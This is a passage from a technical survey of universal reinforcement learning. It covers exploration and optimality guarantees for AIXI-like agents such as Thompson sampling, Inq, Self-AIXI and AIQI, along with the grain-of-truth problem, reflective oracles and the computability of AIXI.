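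Leike explains why this works by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups. The first group contains environments whose best policy also does well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Environments in the second group predict more reward than the true environment can give, and they lose weight when the agent follows their best policy and gets less. Those in the third group predict too little reward, and they lose weight when the agent draws one from the first group and gets more. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and getting data about the best policy.

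Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean:

E[V∗(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞

where E averages over the histories the agent might produce. This means that the probability of a large gap at step t goes to zero. Large gaps may still occur infinitely often, as long as they become unlikely at any given step.

This condition neither implies the weak one nor follows from it. A policy that makes a mistake at every time step that is a power of two meets the weak condition but isn't optimal in mean, because the mistakes at those steps are certain. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later mistakenly cited the Leike paper as showing that it is. The result in mean holds even if the horizon grows in proportion to time, a case the result for BayesExp doesn't cover.

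Leike and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling fails the strong condition. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the other, α, leads to a different state and gives no reward. In some environments in the class, taking α twice eventually opens a path to higher reward, but in the true environment it never does. The agent can never rule out that the path will open later, so it keeps drawing an environment where taking α twice is optimal. After the first α it would do better to turn back, but it has committed itself to the drawn environment for a whole horizon. With a discount of 0.9, the best value at that moment is 0.45 and the agent's is at most 0.405, so a gap of at least 0.045 recurs forever. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing again at every step would solve this, under strong assumptions about the discount.

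Exploration of this kind can also be wasteful. Suppose there are 1,001 arms, where arm 1 gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other thousand gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 0.01 per step. A Thompson sampling agent always draws an environment in which some other arm gives 1, so it tries about 500 of those arms on average before it finds the right one. Even if each failure takes only one step, it needs about 50,000 steps at the higher reward to make up for the search.

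### Inq

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to prove that strong asymptotic optimality is possible. Like BayesExp, Inq looks for policies with high expected information gain, which they call expeditions. It considers expeditions of every length m but never commits to finishing one.

At each step, Inq may take the next action of an m-step expedition that began k steps ago, with probability

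min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · G }

where G is the gain it expected from that expedition at the start and η is a constant. The upper limit is 1/2 for an expedition of one step, 1/12 for each step of a two-step expedition and 1/36 for each step of a three-step one. Added up over all lengths and starting times, these limits come to 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes AIXI's action.

To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it at random three times in a row, which has a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Choosing again at each step avoids the commitment that makes Thompson sampling fail. Partway through an expedition, Inq is still likely to return to AIXI's action at the next step, so its value does not drop sharply.

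The proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information for Inq to gain. If the expected gain from the best m-step expedition exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Inq would complete infinitely many such expeditions and gain unlimited information, which is impossible when the prior has finite entropy. The expected gain therefore goes to zero for every m, and so does the probability of exploring. Once the expected gain is small, Inq accurately predicts the results of every m-step course of action, including those it does not take. If m covers nearly all of the effective horizon, AIXI's choice is then close to the best one in the true environment.

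Cohen and colleagues make the entropy finite by using a prior proportional to 2^(−(1+δ)K(ν)), for some small positive δ, instead of 2^(−K(ν)). This gives complicated environments slightly less weight. They also need a bounded horizon, because an agent with a growing horizon might have to predict ever longer stretches of the future before it has learned about them. They suspect, without much confidence, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is not computable, and no computable agent can be strongly optimal in this class, even if it acts at random.

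Cohen and colleagues compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids where one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They averaged the results over 50 runs. The three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which often drew an environment whose reward lay beyond its planning horizon of six steps and then moved at random. Exploring well in these grids mostly means visiting new cells, so the test provides little evidence about environments where useful exploration is harder to recognise.

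### Self-AIXI

When BayesExp and Inq are not exploring, they still use AIXI's plan, which requires searching through every possible sequence of future actions and percepts. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 to avoid this search. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions using a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It works out how much reward each available action would bring if it then behaved as ζ predicts, and takes the best one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues suggest in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

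Such an agent can fail to explore because it wrongly predicts its own actions. In the two-arm example, with a discount of 0.9 and a belief of 0.2 that B is good, AIXI values a trial of B at 0.556 because it plans to stay with B if B turns out well. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would go back to A whatever happened, it values the trial at only 0.484, less than the 0.5 it gets from A. It therefore never pulls B, and never finds out how it would react to the result.

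Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the agent's own policy must be among those in ζ, a grain-of-truth condition. The result doesn't address AIXI's lack of exploration, since an agent that converges to AIXI may also converge to the worse arm. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to get the right data.

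In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee object to another assumption in the proof, which Catt and colleagues called off-policy sensibility. They consider it ad hoc and remove it by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a fixed probability τ at every step. With |A| actions available, it follows any given sequence of m actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^m. Its predictions become accurate even for actions it usually rejects, as with any policy that acts at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee still need the grain-of-truth condition, and their agent's value eventually comes within some ε of the best in the true environment. How small ε can be depends on τ, because the agent never stops taking random actions.

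### AIQI

Kim and Lee went further with a new agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). It predicts its own future reward directly from the history and the action it is considering, without any model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning works this way, but researchers had previously proved such optimality results only for agents that model their environment.

AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It learns from the returns that followed its earlier actions. Each return is known only after H steps, so a predictor that needed a return at every step would have to wait for data. AIQI therefore uses N predictors, where N is at least H, and each handles only every Nth step. At each step, with probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it picks an action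 at random.

By the theorem, if the discount is geometric or falls faster, then for any ε > 0 some choice of these settings makes AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in the true environment. For a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a τ of up to 0.001, with at least 1,000 levels, a return over 66 steps and 104 predictors.

The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate even for short sequences of actions it rarely takes. The action with the highest predicted return is then almost the best one, given how AIQI will behave later. The whole policy could still be poor, because each choice could be the best response to poor later choices. But Kim and Lee show that the policy's total gap from optimal is at most the discounted sum of the gaps at each step, plus a term that shrinks as one looks further ahead. With a discount of 0.9, if each choice is within 0.01 of the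 best, the whole policy is within about 0.1 of optimal.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of predictors must contain the true distribution of its returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own policy, and therefore on the predictors. Kim and Lee note that reflective oracles, a known construction, can satisfy this circular requirement.

The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes. With τ = 0.001 and two actions, the chance that AIQI chooses down three times in a row by exploring is (0.0005)³, or about one in eight billion. In the up-and-down example, it could therefore miss the better reward for a very long time.

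AIQI can also act suboptimally when another policy produced its history. Suppose the environment consists of two-step rounds. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of a round if it took action 1 twice, 0.2 if it began with any other action, and 0 otherwise. Another policy produced the history, and when it began with action 1, it took action 1 again only one time in ten. AIQI learns that rounds beginning with action 1 earned 0.1 on average and other rounds earned 0.2, so it begins with a different action. A Bayes-optimal agent that modelled the environment would learn the rules from the same history and take action 1 twice. Kim and Lee use a similar construction to prove that AIQI is not necessarily self-optimising. A teacher who explores on the agent's behalf is therefore less useful to AIQI than to AIXI.

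| Agent | How it explores | Optimality proved in the true environment | Condition on the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | for a whole horizon, when it expects to learn enough | weak | horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | follows the best policy for one drawn environment | in mean | none |
| Inq | takes random steps of informative expeditions | strong | bounded horizon |
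| Self-AIXI with random actions | at a fixed rate | strong, within ε | geometric or faster |
| AIQI | at a fixed rate | strong, within ε | geometric or faster |

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against a computable approximation of AIXI. Both use context tree weighting, a fast prediction method that averages over many models with short memories. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it, a simplified form of poker with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. In all three, over eight runs each, AIQI earned more reward than the AIXI approximation for the same computing time, because it did not have to search through possible futures.

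These results measure speed. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance if given far more computation, and Kim and Lee reduced its search on the grid to keep the running time manageable. The experiments don't test the guarantee, because the AIQI tested had only one predictor for each step in its return, fewer than the theorem requires, and began by exploring at almost every step.

### Curiosity and destruction

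All these guarantees compare the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from the history it has already reached. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, even an agent that destroys itself on the first step therefore counts as asymptotically optimal.

This also explains how the agents can be asymptotically optimal in both mirrored environments, where action B leads to a reward of 1 forever in one and 0 forever in the other. An agent that stays with A keeps a gap in one of them, but once it has taken B, its gap is zero in both. So an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must take B at some point. Leike and colleagues likewise point out that such an agent has to explore traps in case they contain something valuable.

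Cohen and colleagues turned this into a general theorem in their 2020 paper. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1, though single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. They prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in such an environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

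An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The event of most interest is the agent's destruction. The theorem holds for every event, so it doesn't depend on how one defines destruction.

The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable policy infinitely often from any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried one of these policies only finitely many times, say seven. Then there is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries that policy an eighth time, and gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. The agent can't distinguish the two environments without that eighth try. If it never tried the policy again, it would stay well below the optimum in the second environment,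 so it would not be strongly optimal.

The agent therefore tries every such policy infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal agents facing dangers that come up in a positive share of all steps.

They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even in environments that do contain a heaven. AIQI does too, by definition. Whenever a situation comes up, AIQI follows any given sequence of actions with at least a fixed probability, so if the situation keeps recurring, it will follow the sequence infinitely often.

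An agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. That label is an interpretation, and they concede that it doesn't suit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself anyway. But they argue that an agent with as many options as a person would lose many of its other options if it lost every means of self-destruction. An agent that had made its surroundings completely safe would also count as incapacitated, even though its owner might find that acceptable. The theorem also sets no time limit for destruction, so an agent that explores rarely could survive for a long time.

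### Why AIXI's caution can be the better bet

Suppose staying with A gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and AIXI assigns a 1% chance to B leading to a reward of 1 forever and a 99% chance to it leading to 0 forever. AIXI stays with A, because staying is worth 0.5 and taking B is worth only 0.01. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in both environments eventually takes B, even if the chance of a good result is one in a billion.

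Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity every day. AIXI would not try either if it had the same beliefs.

This defence depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate, and a dogmatic prior can make the agent expect a danger that doesn't exist. An asymptotically optimal agent is guaranteed to correct such a false fear eventually, but only because it is also guaranteed to test its justified fears.

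Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It usually takes the action that is best under its beliefs, as AIXI does, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives weight to the mentor's true policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

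It was hard to say how long a teacher would have to keep teaching an ordinary Bayesian agent. Mentee decides this itself, based on how much information it still expects to gain. But its guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since it may never discover a good action that the mentor would not take. Mentee is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### Recoverability and regret

In environments where mistakes can be repaired, exploration is much less dangerous, and one can then judge the agent on its whole life, usually by its regret. A policy's regret over m steps is the highest undiscounted total reward that any policy could expect, minus the total that this policy expects. An agent that falls into a trap on the first step has a gap of zero from then on, but its regret grows with every step. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero.

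Leike and colleagues call an environment ν recoverable if

sup | E[V∗(ν, hₜ) when the best policy has acted so far] − E[V∗(ν, hₜ) when π has acted so far] | → 0 as t → ∞

where the supremum is over all policies π. In other words, even if the agent has followed the worst possible policy up to step t, switching to the best policy at that point recovers almost all of the value. They proved that if the true environment is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, its regret grows more slowly than m. The discount weights must also be positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than time. In an ordinary bandit, earlier pulls do not change what the arms pay later, so it is recoverable with any discount.

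When actions change the agent's situation, recoverability depends on the horizon. Suppose mistakes have left the agent ten steps away from a place where it gets a reward of 1 at every step, and it gets nothing on the way back. With a discount of 0.9, those ten steps account for 65% of the remaining discount weight, whether the mistake comes at step 100 or at step one million. With the discount γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows, so the share falls over time.

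| Step | Share of value lost in a ten-step return, discount 0.9 | Share lost, growing horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 0.5% |

Leike and colleagues state that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating decision process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent only partly observes the state. A process is weakly communicating, roughly, if the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. With geometric discounting, such processes are not recoverable in general, because the agent would have to recover ever faster as time passes.

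A trap makes an environment unrecoverable, and in such an environment even a fully informed agent can have regret proportional to m. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 once and 0.4 forever after, while the alternative gives 0.5 forever. With a discount of 0.5, the first action has a value of 0.7 and the alternative 0.5, so the informed agent takes the first. At every later step it receives 0.1 less than the alternative would have given.

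AIXI has no guarantee of sublinear regret, even in a recoverable environment, because it need not be asymptotically optimal in mean. In the two-arm case with a discount of 0.9, it loses 400,000 units of reward in a million steps if it never tries the better arm. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, m, in every recoverable environment in its class, under the same assumptions about the discount. Inq is too, because strong asymptotic optimality implies asymptotic optimality in mean. But Inq's theorem requires a bounded horizon, so its guarantee covers bandits but not the decision processes that become recoverable only when the horizon grows.

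## Environments that contain other agents like AIXI

AIXI's learning guarantees require the true environment to be in its class of environments. This condition fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, such as an opponent in a game. AIXI can then lose even on-policy convergence, which otherwise holds for any prior, no matter how little the agent explores.

### Why AIXI's class leaves out AIXI

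For any computable policy, some environment defeats it by running a copy of the policy and rewarding only the actions the copy doesn't take. If AIXI were computable, its class would contain such an environment μ for AIXI itself. Since μ is deterministic and some policy would get a reward of 1 in it at every step, AIXI would always expect a value of at least w(μ). But AIXI would get 0 at every step, so by on-policy convergence its estimate would have to approach 0. This is a contradiction, so AIXI is not computable.

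The class also contains environments that are only lower semicomputable, but an environment that contains AIXI and shows its moves to another player is not one of these either. If it were, a computer could approximate the probabilities of those moves from below and wait until one rose above 1/2 to learn which move AIXI makes. AIXI would then be computable, which it is not.

A policy within ε of the best value in the mixture is easier to compute than an optimal one. Such a policy is, in general, limit computable, which is still a level above the class of environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise note that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers.

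### Two players who cannot both be right

Matching pennies shows what AIXI loses when its environment contains another agent like it. In each round, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. For simplicity, suppose that both players know these rules, care only about the next round and choose deterministically, as AIXI does. Each is uncertain only about how the other chooses.

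Each player expects at least 1/2 from every round, because at least one of its two moves must have an expected value of 1/2 or more. But every round has a loser, and the true value of the loser's move is 0 because both moves are already determined. At least one player loses infinitely often and overestimates its own value by at least 1/2 each time, so on-policy convergence fails for that player.

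This could not happen if each player gave the other's policy a positive weight. Suppose that weight is one in a thousand. A player could then give the other's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because each such error at least halves the probability it assigns to everything it has seen, and that probability cannot fall below one in a thousand. After at most 18 rounds, neither player could make another such error, so both would have to win every round, which is impossible.

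### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose Bayes-optimal players repeat a known game forever and see each other's moves. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the other players' policies some weight, the players eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

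The difficulty is finding a class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal replies to it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example that works, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their paper, each round gives a player these rewards:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.75 | 0 |
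| Defect | 1 | 0.25 |

Every policy in the class cooperates until some step t, which may be infinite, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to such an opponent is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the Bayes-optimal reply.

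*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing reply need not help. If player 2 learns that player 1 may use a new policy, player 2's beliefs and best reply change. Player 1's class then lacks player 2's new reply, and adding it changes player 1's best reply in turn. A solution has to be a class that already contains the players that are optimal for it.

### Reflective oracles

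Leike and colleagues found such a class with the help of a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and answers whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The program T can use random bits and can call the same oracle. Two rules restrict the answers:

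- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

Otherwise, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random prevents contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would break a rule. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither rule applies.

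The oracle also handles programs that run forever without output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and runs forever otherwise. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 1/2 and no for any p above 3/4. If it switches from yes to no at 0.6, it in effect gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4. The oracle turns every semimeasure into a proper probability measure this way, and it assigns the missing probability identically for all programs that use it.

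Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had already proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that finds one in the limit. At stage k, it assigns a tentative answer to each of the first k questions on a list. Each answer is a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). The search then uses these answers to run the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether either rule is broken. If so, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the search revises any given answer only finitely often.

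### A class that contains its own optimal players

For a fixed reflective oracle, the new class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce, including all the computable ones. The Bayesian mixture over the class is also in the class.

A Bayes-optimal player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose their values under the mixture are 0.6 and 0.5. The player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. If the values are equal, either answer leads to an optimal action. Without the oracle, a program that compared two equal values by computing them ever more precisely would run forever.

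The Bayes-optimal player is therefore a program that uses the oracle, and an environment that contains this player is in the class. Leike and colleagues prove this for every lower semicomputable prior over the class.

In matching pennies, a player with no reason to prefer either side can use the oracle's random answer to choose. If both players do this, each correctly assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other's moves. One player still loses each round, but both were right to estimate the round's value at 1/2 beforehand.

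Earlier work seemed to rule out such a solution. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that if the rewards are changed by small random real numbers, players almost never find two moves exactly equal in value. They then have no reason to randomise, so they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues reply in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the new class is countable, so it does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. Where programs never stop, the oracle can also fill the gaps they leave so that the two moves have exactly equal value.

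Results by Nachbar rule out classes that meet several conditions at once. One is that for every randomising policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some fixed probability. The new class breaks this condition because one of its policies uses the oracle to do the opposite of the t-th program on a list at step t, so every deterministic policy in the class at some point takes an action that this policy never would.

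### Known and unknown games

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove that Bayes-optimal players who know the game and whose priors contain a grain of truth eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε above 0. The proof assumes that the game is computable and repeats forever, and that the players see each other's moves and all use the same oracle. The 2016 paper claimed a similar result without a full proof. It also said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

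Bayes-optimality is no longer enough if the players do not know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies and two dogmatic priors. Let α and β be the two sides of the coin. Player 1 believes that any departure from the sequence α, α, β, α, α, β, … leads to a reward of 0 forever, and player 2 believes the same about departures from always choosing α. The sides match in two rounds out of three, so player 1 gets an average reward of 2/3 and player 2 gets 1/3. Each player expects more reward from staying with its sequence than from departing, so neither departs.

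Player 1 could win every round by always choosing α, and player 2 could win every round by choosing β, β, α repeatedly. The players therefore stay far from equilibrium forever. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and both players learn to predict the rewards they actually get, but they fail to reach equilibrium because neither tries a different strategy.

Players do converge if they use Thompson sampling, which follows the best policy for an environment drawn at random from the player's beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every player and every ε above 0, the probability that the player's policy is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. This holds even if the players do not know that there are other players.

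For each player, the game and the other players together form a single environment in the class. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the probability that the player's gap is ε or more goes to zero. The theorem therefore covers any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in this class and that a program with access to the oracle can run.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the players also need a prior whose weights add up to exactly 1, since otherwise a player might try to draw an environment and get none. The standard weights 2^(−K(ν)) add up to less than 1, so they can't be used unchanged. With suitable weights and a limit-computable oracle, the players' policies are limit computable and the result holds in every computable game.

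### When fear of retaliation prevents exploration

Suppose a player knows the rules of the prisoner's dilemma above, and both it and its opponent have always cooperated. The player assigns probability p to the opponent cooperating whatever happens, and probability 1 − p to the opponent responding to a single defection by defecting forever.

With a discount of 0.9, continuing to cooperate is worth 0.75. If the player defects and the opponent never retaliates, the player can keep defecting for a value of 1. If the opponent does retaliate, the player gets 1 once and 0.25 from then on, for a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if

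p + 0.325(1 − p) > 0.75

which means that p must exceed 0.63. A player with p = 0.6 values defection at 0.73 and never tries it. If the opponent would in fact always cooperate, the player loses 0.25 at every step. It learns nothing that could correct its belief, since both kinds of opponent respond to cooperation in the same way.

In the earlier case with two arms, a more patient agent was more willing to explore, because a failed trial used up only one step. Here the loss is permanent, so a more patient agent is less willing to explore. The threshold for p rises from 0.33 with a discount of 0.5 to 0.66 with a discount of 0.99.

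The theorem for known games allows such a mistake because it covers only how the players act, not how they would respond to a defection that never happens. Two players who cooperate because they each fear retaliation act the same way as two players in equilibrium who really would retaliate.

A Thompson sampling player eventually learns whether its opponent retaliates, because it defects whenever it draws the hypothesis that the opponent never does. With p = 0.6, it has a 60% chance of drawing that hypothesis first. Even with p = 0.01, if it draws again every 44 steps, it will defect after about 4,400 steps on average. Its reward then rises from 0.75 to 1 if the opponent always cooperates, but falls permanently to 0.25 if the opponent retaliates.

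Leike notes that the convergence theorem does not imply that two Thompson sampling players will learn to cooperate, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. When both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Whether the players can share an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, because the rules don't determine every answer. A player's class includes computable opponents whichever oracle the player uses, but it may not include an opponent that relies on a different oracle. If it doesn't, the proof of convergence no longer applies.

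Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. It is less clear why two independently built agents would stop in the same way.

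### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that predicts its own behaviour faces a similar problem even without an opponent. AIXI treats its actions as inputs and predicts only percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's universal mixture to predict actions and percepts as one sequence, so its own actions become evidence about the world. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, and the mixture is not guaranteed to give weight to that planning process.

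Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint mixture can fail even in an environment where the reward simply equals the last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, its predictions of the reward never converge to the correct ones. AIXI's ordinary mixture does converge, because the weight of the correct environment never falls below its starting value. In the joint mixture, a hypothesis also loses weight when it predicts the actions poorly, even if it predicts every reward correctly.

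Rescaling the mixture so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, provided the percepts never stop. It is an open problem whether a similar result holds for random environments. The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so nobody has shown that the agent fails when it picks its own actions.

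A shared oracle is easier to justify here, because a single agent can use the same one to predict both itself and its environment. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts jointly. If a program with access to the oracle can also produce the true environment, the agent's predictions converge on the history it actually experiences. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues also use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The original proof about Self-AIXI had assumed that its policy class met this condition.

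Like Self-AIXI, this agent can still fail to explore because it is uncertain about its own future actions. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent that could easily swim to a better island stays where it is because it isn't certain it would swim once in the water. Wyeth proposed a theorem that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it trusted itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken.

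Meulemans and colleagues take self-prediction furthest in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a likely copy of itself, and assigns probability q to the other making the same choice. It expects 0.75q from cooperating and 0.25q + (1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 2/3. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always defects, because defecting gives 0.25 more whatever the other does.

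Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior has a grain of truth about the universe it is in, the agents' predictions converge and their play approaches an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents can meet the grain-of-truth condition by constructing a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. The predictor's class includes all computable universes.

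Agents in this equilibrium can be wrong about actions they never take. The player that cooperates because it wrongly fears retaliation has the best policy according to its beliefs and correctly predicts everything it sees. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to prove convergence to an equilibrium based on how the agents' choices are actually linked.

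## How closely a computer can approximate AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, but a program can approach some uncomputable quantities, though not all, by improving its guesses forever. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter found that whether a program can approach AIXI in this way depends on whether one wants its exact choices or only nearly optimal ones, and on a detail in the definition of value. Leike and Hutter (2017) corrected and extended these results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*.

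### The halting problem and the levels above it

The halting problem is to tell whether a given program ever stops. If a program H could always do this, one could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops otherwise. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

A computer can still reach the right answer even when it can't confirm that the answer is right. It starts with the guess "never stops", runs the program, and changes the guess to "stops" if the program does. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is correct. But a guess of "never stops" may still change, even after a million steps. A question is limit computable if some program makes guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

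*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no general method can tell when such guesses have settled. If a method could always name a stage after which the guess no longer changes, we could solve the halting problem by waiting for that stage in the guesses about D, or any other program, and reading off the answer.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating searches they require. In the table, the dots stand for a condition that a program can check in finite time, such as whether another program has stopped within k steps.

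| Level | Questions it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ | those a program can decide | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ⁰₁ | "for some k, …" | Does it ever stop? |
| Π⁰₁ | "for every k, …" | Does it run forever? |
| Δ⁰₂ | those a program can answer with guesses that settle | Does exactly one of these two programs stop? |
| Π⁰₂ | "for every i there is a k such that …" | Does this program keep printing symbols forever? |
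| Δ⁰₃ | those a program with a halting oracle can answer with guesses that settle | Does exactly one of these two programs keep printing forever? |

By the limit lemma, a classical result, the questions in Δ⁰₂ are exactly those a computer could decide with a halting oracle, which gives the correct answer to whether any program halts. Each further level requires a stronger oracle, or one more limit nested inside the last. Leike and Hutter note that Δ⁰₂ is the highest level an ordinary computer can approach, so the most important question about AIXI is whether it lies in Δ⁰₂ or above it.

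A problem is Σ⁰₁-hard if a solution to it could be used to solve every problem in Σ⁰₁, including the halting problem. Such a problem is not computable, but it may be limit computable, as the halting problem is. A Π⁰₂-hard problem is not even limit computable.

### Why no AIXI is computable

If AIXI were computable, it would fail in some computable environment μ. In Leike and Hutter's version of the argument, μ gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy π, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has deviated. By on-policy convergence, the estimated value of π approaches 0, but deviating is always worth at least w(μ) under the mixture ξ. At some step π is therefore not optimal under ξ, which contradicts the definition of AIXI, so AIXI cannot be computable.

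If w(μ) is one in a billion, the estimate may take a very long time to fall far enough, but it must eventually. The proof uses only one fact about learning, on-policy convergence, which holds for every universal prior. The theorem therefore covers AIXI on every reference machine, even one with a dogmatic prior. A dogmatic AIXI keeps to its policy only while it expects some reward from it, and in μ that expectation disappears.

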